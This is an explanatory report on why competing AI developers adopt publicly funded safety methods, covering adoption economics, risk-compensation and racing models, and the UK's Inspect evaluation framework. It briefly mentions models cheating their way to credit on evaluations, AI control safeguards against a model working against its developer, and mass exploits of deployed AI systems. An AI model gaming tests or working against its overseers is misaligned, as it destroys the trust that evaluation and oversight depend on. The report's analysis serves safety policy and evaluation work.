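# Publicly funded AI safety research: what makes competing developers adopt it

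## What publicly funded shared safety research is, and what counts as uptake

Publicly funded AI safety research is work on measuring and reducing the dangers of AI systems that governments carry out in their own institutes or fund through grants. Much of it concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The results are meant chiefly for the developers that train and release the most advanced of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and they are not obliged to use a result just because a government paid for it.

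A shared method is any safety output of this kind that a funder offers to several developers. One recent catalogue of what such work could produce is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026. More than 100 people from developers, government institutes, universities and civil society contributed to it. Shared methods fall into five kinds:

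- Software. In May 2024 the UK government released Inspect, an evaluation framework: a program in which testers write, run, score and log evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
- Test sets. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, and its South Korean counterpart jointly tested whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using tools) can complete routine workflows without leaking data. Tasks of this sort, once packaged, let any developer put its own agents through the same test.
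- Techniques. Filtering weapons-related material out of a model's training data is one. Contributors to the Consensus rate careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to strip out of a model after release.
- Classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. A classifier might flag AI-generated images or sexual abuse material.
- Written procedures. A companion report to the Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, among them "least privilege", the rule that an agent gets only the access its task requires.

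Several governments pay for such work. The UK funds the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers within about a year of its start, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). It also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund for research on making models behave as people intend. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, does this work within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Singapore pays for its own institute and convened the meetings that produced the Consensus. Canada's national AI safety institute agreed in 2024 to exchange testing expertise and staff with the British one. The European Union funds research through multi-year framework programmes, currently Horizon Europe,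 and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

### Research that rivals can share

Pre-competitive research is research whose results rivals can share because they compete on later products. The glossary in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010) defines pre-competitive collaboration as competitors working together on goals that a group can reach more effectively and that may benefit everyone. Contreras and Vertinsky's *Pre-Competition* (2016) describes such research as usually early-stage work on tools or data that aren't tied to a particular product.

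Shared research among competitors is older than the AI industry. Contreras and Vertinsky trace the first prominent consortia to the US computer industry in the 1980s, where they were part of a government-backed response to foreign competition. Around the same time, the Department of Defense helped form Sematech, a consortium of semiconductor makers. Drug companies later worked alongside the Human Genome Project through the SNP Consortium, which released data on DNA markers to the public.

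People disagree about where pre-competitive work ends. In the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), one speaker, Eck, offers two possible boundaries. Pre-competitive work could cover everything before a clinical proof of concept, or it could also include rivals establishing the proof of concept together. US antitrust law does not settle the question because it does not recognise the category.

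*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defined "areas of mutual interest" as research products and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. It compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards. The 2026 edition keeps the comparison but defines areas of mutual interest as those in which collaboration carries "minimal downside risks", with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. This is a weaker claim, because a developer that loses little by sharing does not necessarily gain from it, and a company with a product to ship may need to expect a gain before it shares.

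### Why developers supply too little of it

The economic case for public money starts from the idea of a public good, which is non-rival (one party's use leaves as much for everyone else) and non-excludable (people who paid nothing still benefit). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. It contrasts them with "club goods" such as academic journals, which many people can read at once but a publisher can put behind a paywall. A published test method is close to a pure public good, because Anthropic can run it without taking anything from OpenAI, and so can a developer that contributed nothing.

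Suppose a method costs *c* to build, is worth *b* to each of *n* developers, and spares the public harm worth *h*. A developer acting alone will build it only if *b* is greater than *c*, but the method is worth building for society whenever *nb + h* is greater than *c*. As an invented example, suppose the method costs £10 million, five developers would each gain £3 million from it, and it would avoid £20 million of harm. The total benefit is £35 million, but no single developer would spend £10 million to gain £3 million, so each does better to wait for another to pay.

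The public's share, *h*, has little effect on a developer's finances. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may also fall behind faster rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that developers relieve this competitive pressure by working together on safety research.

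Nobody seems to have measured how large the shortfall is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that one "should strongly suspect" undersupply of exploratory safety research, because its benefits spill over to others and its costs are fixed and upfront. The paper concludes that public grants remain essential, but it also considers a less conventional remedy, compulsory insurance. If the insurer were a mutual owned by developers, or a joint body of insurers, compulsory membership would in effect make the members pay for safety research together.

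Firms underinvested in shared test methods long before AI. In *Modeling and Measuring the Economic Roles of Technology Infrastructure*, Tassey (2008), an economist at NIST, divided an industry's technology into three parts. Generic technology is the proof that a concept works, as when Bell Labs showed that solid-state physics could yield a transistor. Proprietary technology is what each firm builds on that proof and sells. The third part, which Tassey called infratechnologies, includes measurement and test methods, scientific and engineering data, quality-control techniques and the technical basis for standards. Rival firms all use infratechnologies, but they invest too little in them because the benefits spill over so widely.

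Tassey put the relation into an equation for the new proprietary knowledge that a firm produces:

ΔKE = η · e^(−KN/RE) · RE^λ

RE is the firm's spending on applied research, λ is a scale parameter and KN is the industry's generic technology. Shared test methods affect η, the research efficiency that comes from infratechnologies and standards. η multiplies everything else and is the same for every firm in the industry. Better test methods therefore raise the return on every rival's research, which benefits the industry but gives no single firm much reason to pay for them.

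The rest of the equation is less convincing. KN has a minus sign because Tassey treats it as a hurdle, the early research that somebody must complete before private money follows. Yet he also holds that applied research achieves very little without generic technology, whereas the equation makes the exponential term largest when KN is zero. The argument about η does not depend on resolving this conflict. Tassey grants that the data needed to estimate the equation are not yet available, so the equation describes incentives but does not measure them.

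Evaluation frameworks and test sets closely fit Tassey's description of infratechnologies. But the test methods he had in mind mostly help a firm make and sell its product, whereas a safety evaluation can also give it a reason to delay a product. His explanation of why firms underfund such tools applies to AI more easily than any assumption that firms will use the tools once someone else has paid for them.

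Not every part of safety research is a public good. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, money and specialist staff are rival and excludable, and that only a few institutions have the expertise to apply a method. Some safety measures also advance capabilities, or need advanced capabilities to work, so a government may prefer to keep them at home even though sharing them would make AI safer everywhere. The public-good argument is strongest for knowledge that anyone can copy and use at little expense, and weaker for methods that need a large team and a lot of computing power.

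### Three levels of uptake

Tassey adds that infrastructure of this kind must be widely used to be effective. The public gets nothing for its money from a test method that nobody runs, so the benefit of funding one depends on uptake. Uptake means a developer's use of a shared method, and it comes in degrees.

Two kinds of document help distinguish degrees of uptake. A system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, describes the tests the developer ran and their results. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and which precautions different results require.

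| Level | What the developer does | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Tries the method, perhaps once | A download traceable to the developer, or a statement of interest |
| Routine use | Runs the method repeatedly in ordinary work | Documented repeated use, for example on several successive models |
| Use in release decisions | Lets the result affect whether or how it releases a model | A system card or safety framework that relies on the result |

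In the last row, "relies" means that the result affects what the developer does. A developer may list a public test and its score among dozens in a system card when it would have gone ahead with the release whatever the score. The evidence of reliance is much stronger when a developer states in advance, in its framework, that a given result triggers a given safeguard, or explains in a system card that a result led it to hold something back.

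Most figures that funders can easily collect relate only to the first level. Downloads, the easiest to gather, are among the hardest to interpret. An automated system may download the same package every time it rebuilds software, while a large company may download a package once and distribute it internally to hundreds of engineers. The counts also include downloads by students, academics and start-ups. Citations mostly reflect attention from other researchers, who may cite a method to criticise it.

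A signature shows what a developer intended when it signed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate with governments on safety evaluations. Six months later, the AI Security Institute reported "real engagement" from companies on testing before release and promised details in due course. The agreement made later testing possible, but it could not show which tests a developer ran or what it did with the results. Staff of all four companies are also listed as contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, but this does not commit their employers to any method in the text.

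Government agencies often survey firms and count how many adopted a method from a public laboratory. Tassey, who had met this problem at NIST, objected that such counts give only a general indication of impact, cannot show cause and effect, and often mislead readers. He also separated outputs, such as a finished test method or a standard, from outcomes, such as its use by industry or a gain in productivity. The release of Inspect was therefore an output, while a developer's reliance on it would be an outcome.

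His practical remedy was a counterfactual question: NIST asked firms what extra costs they would have borne without the public project. The method works best when respondents remember doing without the tool or know of a similar case, and Tassey called it a second-best substitute for records of costs before and after. Researchers also need to ask early, because accurate data become hard to collect after about six years, or three according to managers in some fast-changing industries. For AI, the equivalent is to ask a developer what it would have used without the shared method. If the answer is an in-house tool of equal quality, the public money may have saved some engineering time but had little effect on safety.

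Public evidence can also understate uptake. A developer may run a government's test set every week and never mention it, because the results are sensitive or because nobody asked. The lack of a system-card entry therefore doesn't show that the developer isn't using the test set routinely.

### Known methods and actual practice

The contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus largely agreed on what researchers should work on next, but they also concluded that research was only part of the problem. In their summary, they call for standards and policy to close the gap between "the state of the art and the state of practice", and state that many recent AI incidents could have been prevented with existing methods. On this view, better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

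The summary treats many incidents as preventable, but the chapter on system development says only that "some" could "likely" have been prevented through prompting, fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring. These are judgements by informed people rather than a count of incidents with a cause assigned to each. Many of the contributors work on safety methods for a living and may be inclined to think well of them.

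The gap is easiest to see in particular fields. The contributors consider the science on child sexual abuse material comparatively mature, and they say the main limits on progress are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that survive tampering. For labels and watermarks that identify AI-generated content, they say the largest barrier is standardisation and integration into applications, although the techniques themselves remain imperfect. Secure arrangements for outside auditors are similar, in that engineers know how to build more than developers have put in place.

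In other fields the methods themselves are inadequate, and wider uptake would not fix them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can remove most of its safeguards. Models that stay on their developers' servers are also open to attack. A 2025 competition produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems already in commercial use. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

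For the preventable incidents, the Consensus calls for research into the internal processes at developers that leave safeguards absent or insufficiently applied, and into the incentives that would change those processes.

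## Why a developer adopts a shared method, and when adoption lowers risk

A shared method can be expensive to use even if it is free to download. Engineers have to fit it to the developer's systems, tests take up computing power, and a bad result may delay a product while a rival releases one. The developer weighs this expense and delay against its own benefit. Even if every developer adopts a method, it may do less good than its funder hoped, because a developer that feels safer may take greater risks.

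### The adoption condition

Suppose two rival developers each decide whether to adopt the same method, meaning at least to use it routinely. The decision depends on three amounts:

- *b* is the developer's own benefit, such as fewer costly incidents or less testing software to write in-house.
- *c* is what the developer spends on adopting the method, mainly on staff and computing power. (The previous section used *c* for the cost of building a method, which the public has now paid.)
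- *d* is the profit that moves to the rival if the rival does not adopt, for instance because its model comes out earlier or refuses fewer requests.

Together, *c* and *d* make up the developer's safety cost, which many researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax.

A developer that adopts alone ends up with *b − c − d*, and its rival gains *d*. If both adopt, no business moves and each gains *b − c*. If neither adopts, nothing changes. A developer whose rival holds out should therefore adopt only if *b − c − d* is above zero. If the rival adopts, the developer compares *b − c* with the *d* it could win by holding out. Both comparisons lead to the same condition, so adoption pays whatever the rival does only if:

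*b − c > d*

The figures below are invented. They are in millions of dollars, with *b* at 20 throughout.

| Case | Adopt alone | Both adopt | Hold out while the rival adopts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 15, *d* = 10 | −5 | 5 | 10 | Neither adopts |
| *c* = 5, *d* = 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | Both adopt |
| *c* = 5, *d* = 30 | −15 | 15 | 30 | Neither adopts |

Suppose adopting the method costs each developer $15 million (*c*) and $10 million of business is at stake (*d*). Each would gain $5 million if both adopted. But a developer can make $10 million by holding out against a rival that adopts, and it loses $5 million by adopting alone, so neither adopts. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Public money that cuts *c* to $5 million, perhaps by paying engineers to install and maintain the method, makes both adopt. If $30 million of business is at stake, the same subsidy leaves both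 holding out. Even if adopting cost nothing, the method would be worth only $20 million to each developer, less than the $30 million at stake.

The condition also determines how large a subsidy must be. With *d* at 10, *c* must fall below $10 million, so a subsidy of $4 million per developer is wasted, while $6 million works as well as $10 million. Where *d* is very large, a funder may do better to reduce *d* itself. For example, a legal duty on both developers would prevent either from holding out and collecting the business.

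*b* leaves out most of the harm that a method prevents. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case of this, the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, a catastrophe harms every racer, whoever causes it. Because this harm appears in all their payoffs, it cancels out when a racer decides whether to go ahead.

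That result is too strong for a decision about a safety method, because adoption can change the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a developer worth $100 billion, and a method lowers the chance of one by 0.01 percentage points. The method then saves the developer an expected $10 million, which belongs in *b*.

### When a joint commitment is enough

Some methods are more useful to a developer when its rivals use them too. Two companies that run the same evaluation framework can compare results and split the work of maintaining it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) expect a similar benefit for governments, since common testing software would help each country interpret and build on the others' evaluations (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

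Let *n* now stand for this extra gain, which each developer gets only if both adopt. In the first case, *b* was 20, *c* was 15 and *d* was 10. If *n* is 8, each developer gains $13 million when both adopt, which is more than the $10 million it could make by dropping out. If neither adopts, a developer that moves first still loses $5 million. Both adopting and neither adopting are now stable, so the developers can be stuck with neither adopting, the worse outcome, simply because each is waiting for the other.

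A credible joint commitment is enough to get both developers to adopt the method, and once they have, nobody has to enforce it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a developer that broke its promise would make $10 million instead of $5 million, so the promise would need penalties. Whether enforcement is needed depends on the size of *n*. If *n* were $4 million, each developer would make $9 million when both adopted, and dropping out would still be more profitable.

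A developer should adopt the method if the probability that its rival will follow is greater than (*c + d − b*)/*n*, which here is 5/8, or 62.5%. A subsidy of $3 million per developer would lower this threshold to 25%. So a subsidy too small to make adoption profitable by itself can still greatly reduce how much a developer needs to trust a joint announcement before adopting. RAND, a US policy research organisation, used a model of the AGI race to argue that incentives will favour faster development until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each party knows the risks and knows that the others know them too.

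### Methods that cost little business

*d* depends partly on what customers notice. A developer can evaluate an unreleased model without changing anything customers see, but a classifier that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones, and users may leave for a more permissive product. *d* also depends on the level of uptake. A trial loses the developer almost no business, and routine testing costs little if it fits into the existing schedule. The same test can become very expensive once a bad result can delay a release by two months. This would explain how a tool could spread through the industry but rarely determine a release decision.

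Working with rivals has a further drawback if it gives them something useful. Bucknall and colleagues examined this for rival states, using the United States and China as their case study. They assessed four areas of safety research for the risk that cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for sabotage.

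Bucknall and colleagues rate research on verification mechanisms favorably. These are technical procedures for confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a training run used. Most of them confirm what a party has already said and reveal no new way to build a stronger model. Bucknall and colleagues also rate shared protocols favorably, because these mostly record what every party already knows. They consider infrastructure and evaluations harder, except for high-level evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which probably expose nothing sensitive.

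A good evaluation tries to draw out the most a model can do, so a developer that shares its techniques for doing this may help a competitor improve its product. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of cyberattack skills can also reveal weaknesses in real systems, but tests for false or biased content carry less risk.

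These judgements concern national security, so applying them to lost business is an inference, and the ranking may differ for commercial harm. A company might hardly mind a rival using the same test software but object strongly to a verification scheme that revealed how much computing power it had used on its latest model. Written procedures can also favour whoever drafts them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that both states and companies have used standard-setting to advance their own interests. The best candidates for a small *d* are probably evaluation frameworks and procedures that codify common practice, while methods for drawing out a model's full abilities are among the worst.

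A small *d* is possible even between enemies. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and early versions were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Few AI safety methods are as easy to separate from the product they protect.

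### What the developer is trying to satisfy

So far *b* has been a single number, but developers can value the same method for different reasons. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes developers that want safety for its own sake from those that respond to pressure.

The first case is a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares safety researchers' concerns but has a competitor close behind it. Such a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. A method that reduces risk more, or loses less usefulness, therefore has a good chance of adoption. The same holds in a company that cares less about safety if staff with the right expertise can bargain for the measures they think best.

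A developer under outside pressure adopts whatever satisfies the people applying that pressure, who may be regulators, the public, employees who know little about the subject, or risk assessors who must themselves persuade others. Suppose one method would cut a risk by a third through unglamorous changes to internal monitoring, and another would cut it by a twentieth but produce a score that a minister can quote. If both cost the same, the rushed reasonable developer picks the monitoring, but the pressured developer may well pick the score, because *b* now includes the approval that the score brings.

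A funder can't assume that a better safety result will bring more uptake. Redwood Research advises people seeking changes from developers to consider how easy a request is to understand, who happens to like it and whether anyone can verify that the company has complied. It also favours methods that still work when a company is not very sincere about them, such as AI control, which uses safeguards designed to prevent harm even if a model is working against its developer. Outsiders can test these safeguards more robustly than they can test whether a model has the right aims.

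The essay treats pressure as plausibly the more important of the two cases. It draws on its author's experience of thinking through developers' choices and doesn't count actual decisions, so it leaves open how often each motive prevails. Both motives can also exist in one company. Engineers may choose a tool because it is cheap and effective, while their executives care mainly about what they can show a regulator. A method that offers something to both groups is more likely to be adopted.

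### How safer methods can lead to more risk-taking

Even if every developer adopts a good method, total risk may fall by less than the method could deliver, because people tend to take more risk once each step is less dangerous, an effect called risk compensation. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, for example, the extra risk-taking usually cancels only part of the benefit.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues built the safety-performance tradeoff model, which describes the same effect among competing AI developers. Modeling Cooperation turned it into an interactive web app. In the model, the safer a developer makes its system, the lower the maximum performance it can reach. A safety breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, including more capable ones, so the developer has a reason to build a more capable system.

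Suppose developers run a 10% risk of disaster and a new method cuts it to 5%. A more powerful system that used to be too dangerous now looks acceptable. One developer builds it, its rivals follow, and they keep increasing performance until the risk reaches 8%. The risk has then fallen by two percentage points instead of five, so 60% of the safety gain is lost.

The loss can be total. In a stripped-down version, let a developer's payoff be its performance *P* times the chance of avoiding disaster, and let every unit of performance add *k* to the risk:

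payoff = *P* · (1 − *kP*)

The payoff is highest when *P* = 1/(2*k*), where the risk, *kP*, is 50%. If *k* is 5%, the best performance is 10 units. A method that halves *k* to 2.5% raises the best performance to 20 units, but the risk is still 50%. The developer has turned the whole improvement into performance, even without a rival. Competition, harms that fall on outsiders, and a lack of regulation usually make the effect stronger.

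Now suppose that nobody can build a system with more than 12 units of performance. Halving *k* leads the developer to raise performance to 12, where the risk is 30%. Halving *k* again cuts the risk to 15%, because the developer cannot raise performance any further. Modeling Cooperation gives two conditions under which a safety improvement lowers risk. The first, as in this example, is that developers are already at a performance boundary, the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. The second is that the improvement is very large, enough to bring developers to that boundary and then reduce risk further.

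Oddly, safety research may help most when developers are careless. A careless developer is already building the most powerful system it can, so a safer method can't lead it to build a more powerful one. A moderately careful developer has been limiting its system's power, and a small safety improvement may persuade it to remove those limits. The conditions under which adoption lowers risk may also change if safer methods encourage researchers to look for new ways to raise performance, an effect the model leaves out.

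In the model, a safety improvement can make things worse than if nobody had found it, but only if it works at every level of performance and the rules for winning the race take a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Losing part of the improvement's benefit is the more realistic concern, and a rule that limits only the acceptable level of risk would not prevent it. In the example of 10%, 5% and 8%, developers would have complied with a 10% limit throughout.

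### Subsidies that raise or lower safety

Governments can also support safety by making computing power cheaper, for instance through grants or public research clusters. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what developers do with it. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

*p* = *B* · XP^β

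*s* = *A* · XS^α · *p*^(−θ)

XP and XS are the amounts of computing power that go to performance, *p*, and safety, *s*. Safety is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an *s* of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how well each scales with more computing power. θ measures how strongly performance and safety conflict. If it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. If it is negative, performance and safety go together, as they might for self-driving cars, which few people would buy without both.

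A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' combined performance. A disaster takes away the prize and also harms every developer.

For identical developers, cheaper computing power raises safety only if θ is less than α/β. This is because a developer that multiplies both XP and XS by the same factor multiplies *s* by that factor raised to the power α − θβ. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the developer buys four times as much for each purpose, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by about 41% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, they fall by half, because the more capable system adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

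Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to only one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy to the same developer may reduce safety by intensifying the race. The result for large subsidies assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that wants more performance for its own sake would keep pursuing it even without rivals.

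Choosing the right recipient is hard. Where θ is high, helping the more productive developer is usually safer than helping its weaker rival, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. At the highest values of θ that Jensen and colleagues illustrate, paying nobody is safer still. Helping the developer that considers safety more difficult reliably lowers risk only if its rival is far less worried and only the winner can cause a disaster.

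They also tried defining caution as the loss that a developer expects from a disaster. Under this definition, it was better for many inputs to subsidise the less cautious company, because that company compromises more on safety when it falls behind than its cautious rival does.

These findings come from solving the model at many test points and are not mathematical proofs. They also concern a subsidy that developers can spend on performance, whereas a shared safety method is better targeted because it mainly raises *A*, the productivity of safety work. It doesn't remove risk compensation, however, because a developer that reaches its old level of safety with less computing power can use what it saves to compete on performance.

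### Racing models from 2026

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that this happens because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

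Extra resources always speed up development. They may also reduce risk when the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can spend more on safety, but they increase risk when it is above. Whether a subsidy raises or lowers risk therefore depends on the number of competitors as well as on the technical conflict that Jensen and colleagues describe. These results give only the direction of the effects within a model, and they don't show whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

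Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race. Three developers choose how much computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any developer ruins all three.

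Gan then assumes that safety research becomes more productive, roughly as a good shared method would make it, and compares the risk before and after developers change their speed. The last column follows from the other two.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep their speed | Risk after they change it | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
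| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Developers race faster in every case, but roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the gain remains. At double the productivity, they reach the highest research share the model allows, and the proportion of the gain that is lost falls slightly. This fits the idea of a performance boundary.

These percentages describe a scenario, as Gan states, and are not estimates of real risk. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition so that developers devote half their computing power to capability research. The model cannot reproduce that share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. The table illustrates how a gain can shrink without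 disappearing, but it does not support a forecast that 26% to 34% of the next safety advance will be lost.

Gan uses the same model to separate the reasons for racing, asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated danger for a developer to accept it. Under a rule binding all three developers, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to make up for receiving the reward later. A developer in a race requires 8.3%. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because the developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 come from competition for the prize.

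The contest corresponds to *d*, and it dominates partly because Gan chose its strength to produce a fast race. The 8.3% figure drops to 1.7% if the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%. More safety work does not remove the contest, and neither would the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that covers audits but does not limit speed.

The risk also depends on where a developer gets the computing power for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, for a single regulated developer. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate but also prolongs exposure to the systems already in use. A plan that takes the computing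 power from customers and uses more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from the same 75% starting point to 51%. A developer with rivals would find that plan harder to follow, because customers who receive less service can go elsewhere, which raises *d*.

The models differ on whether rivals slow down when one company does. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development should lead its competitors to slow down as well, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to the value each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. With three developers, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is more than three times that value. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

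When one developer cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs too, but only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

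## An open evaluation tool in use: the UK government's Inspect

AISI released its evaluation framework, Inspect, for free in May 2024. Inspect's uptake is one way to check whether developers adopt a method when doing so loses them little business. AISI runs many of its own evaluations in Inspect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026). It develops the software with Meridian Labs, a nonprofit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect.

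### One evaluation, step by step

A capture-the-flag test measures hacking skill. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, on a computer and asks a model to find it. The software's documentation, UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, shows how to build one:

1. The tester supplies a dataset. Each entry contains a prompt, any files the challenge needs and a target, which here is the correct flag.
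2. A solver produces the answer. For a quiz, it can simply send each question to the model. In the hacking test it is an agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits a flag. The tester allows three submissions and stops the agent after 30 messages, so that a stuck agent doesn't run up a large bill.
3. The agent gets two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. Both work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's code away from the tester's own systems.
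4. A scorer compares the answer with the target. The agent passes if the flag appears in the answer it submits.
5. Inspect writes a log, and the tester can open it in a viewer to read the transcript of each attempt.

Scoring is harder when answers are in free text. One sample question asks how to store passwords securely, and the target is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A correct answer could use different words, so Inspect uses a model to judge whether the answer matches. By default, the model under test grades its own answers, but the tester can choose another grader. For mathematical answers such as 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x, which are the same, the documentation shows how to write a scorer that checks whether two expressions are equivalent.

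A score therefore depends on the solver and scorer as well as the model. If a tester allowed ten submissions instead of three, the same model would probably find more flags.

### What keeps the cost of adoption down

Inspect lowers *c*, the developer's spending on adoption, partly by giving testers one interface to more than 20 model providers. A tester who has run a test on an OpenAI model can repeat it on an Anthropic or Google model by changing the model's name in the command. Inspect can also run models on the tester's own machines and test outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

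Add-on packages let users fit Inspect to their own systems without rewriting its core. The UK AI Security Institute lists sandboxes for several kinds of computing infrastructure. It wrote some of these sandboxes, and Meridian Labs and an individual programmer contributed others. Transluce supplied a tool for searching and summarising transcripts.

Users can also start with tests that others have written. AISI, Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created Inspect Evals, which Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described as a repository of tests from the community. It opened in November 2024 with dozens of evaluations, had more than 90 by September 2025 and now has over 200. Before Inspect Evals opened, anyone who wanted to run a published test often had to repair unmaintained research code.

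The hardware needed to run the tests costs a large developer almost nothing. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) recommends 100 gigabytes of free disk space, and the most demanding tests need up to 32 gigabytes of memory. Staff time is the larger expense. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the collection, asked its users for feedback and received detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Users did not fully trust the tests and spent time repeating quality checks. Some tests crashed, and others failed without showing an error, for example by giving credit to a model that had found a way to cheat.

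The logs help with silent failures, because a second team can read a transcript and see how a model got its score. Some errors are hard to find any other way. In the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI, the developer of the Grok models, disclosed a mistake in its earlier model cards. It had reported results from a refusal test in several languages, but because of a faulty setting it had run only the English prompts. xAI found the mistake itself. An outsider could have spotted it in the logs only if xAI had published them, and Inspect leaves that choice to whoever runs the test.

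Even a complete log may not be enough to check a published conclusion. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), an audit of Inspect Evals, points out that getting from a run to a scientific claim often depends on what the maintainers happen to know and on unwritten rules for handling missing results.

### Uptake by evaluators and governments

The clearest evidence of uptake comes from organisations that specialise in testing models. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tried Inspect for three months, then retired its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, contributes code to Inspect and built its cloud testing platform on it. Both organisations use Inspect routinely, and AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted it too.

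Apollo also said what it would have had to do without Inspect, which is the counterfactual question Tassey recommended asking. It would have had to build its own secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models, which it said "would take us months". This is a real saving, but the estimate comes from an endorsement AISI selected for its own announcement.

Unlike developers, evaluators also have no model to sell, so a bad result loses them no customers and *d*, the business that moves to a rival, is close to zero. Good test software is a large part of what they need to do their work. A developer may already have its own software and a team to run it, and would then gain less from Inspect.

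AISI's *Engineering Playbook*, which the UK AI Security Institute announced on 18 June 2026, also seems most useful to evaluators. It describes the infrastructure around Inspect in five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework itself.
- Isolate: containment that matches the danger of the test.
- Connect: a gateway to model providers that records calls and controls spending.
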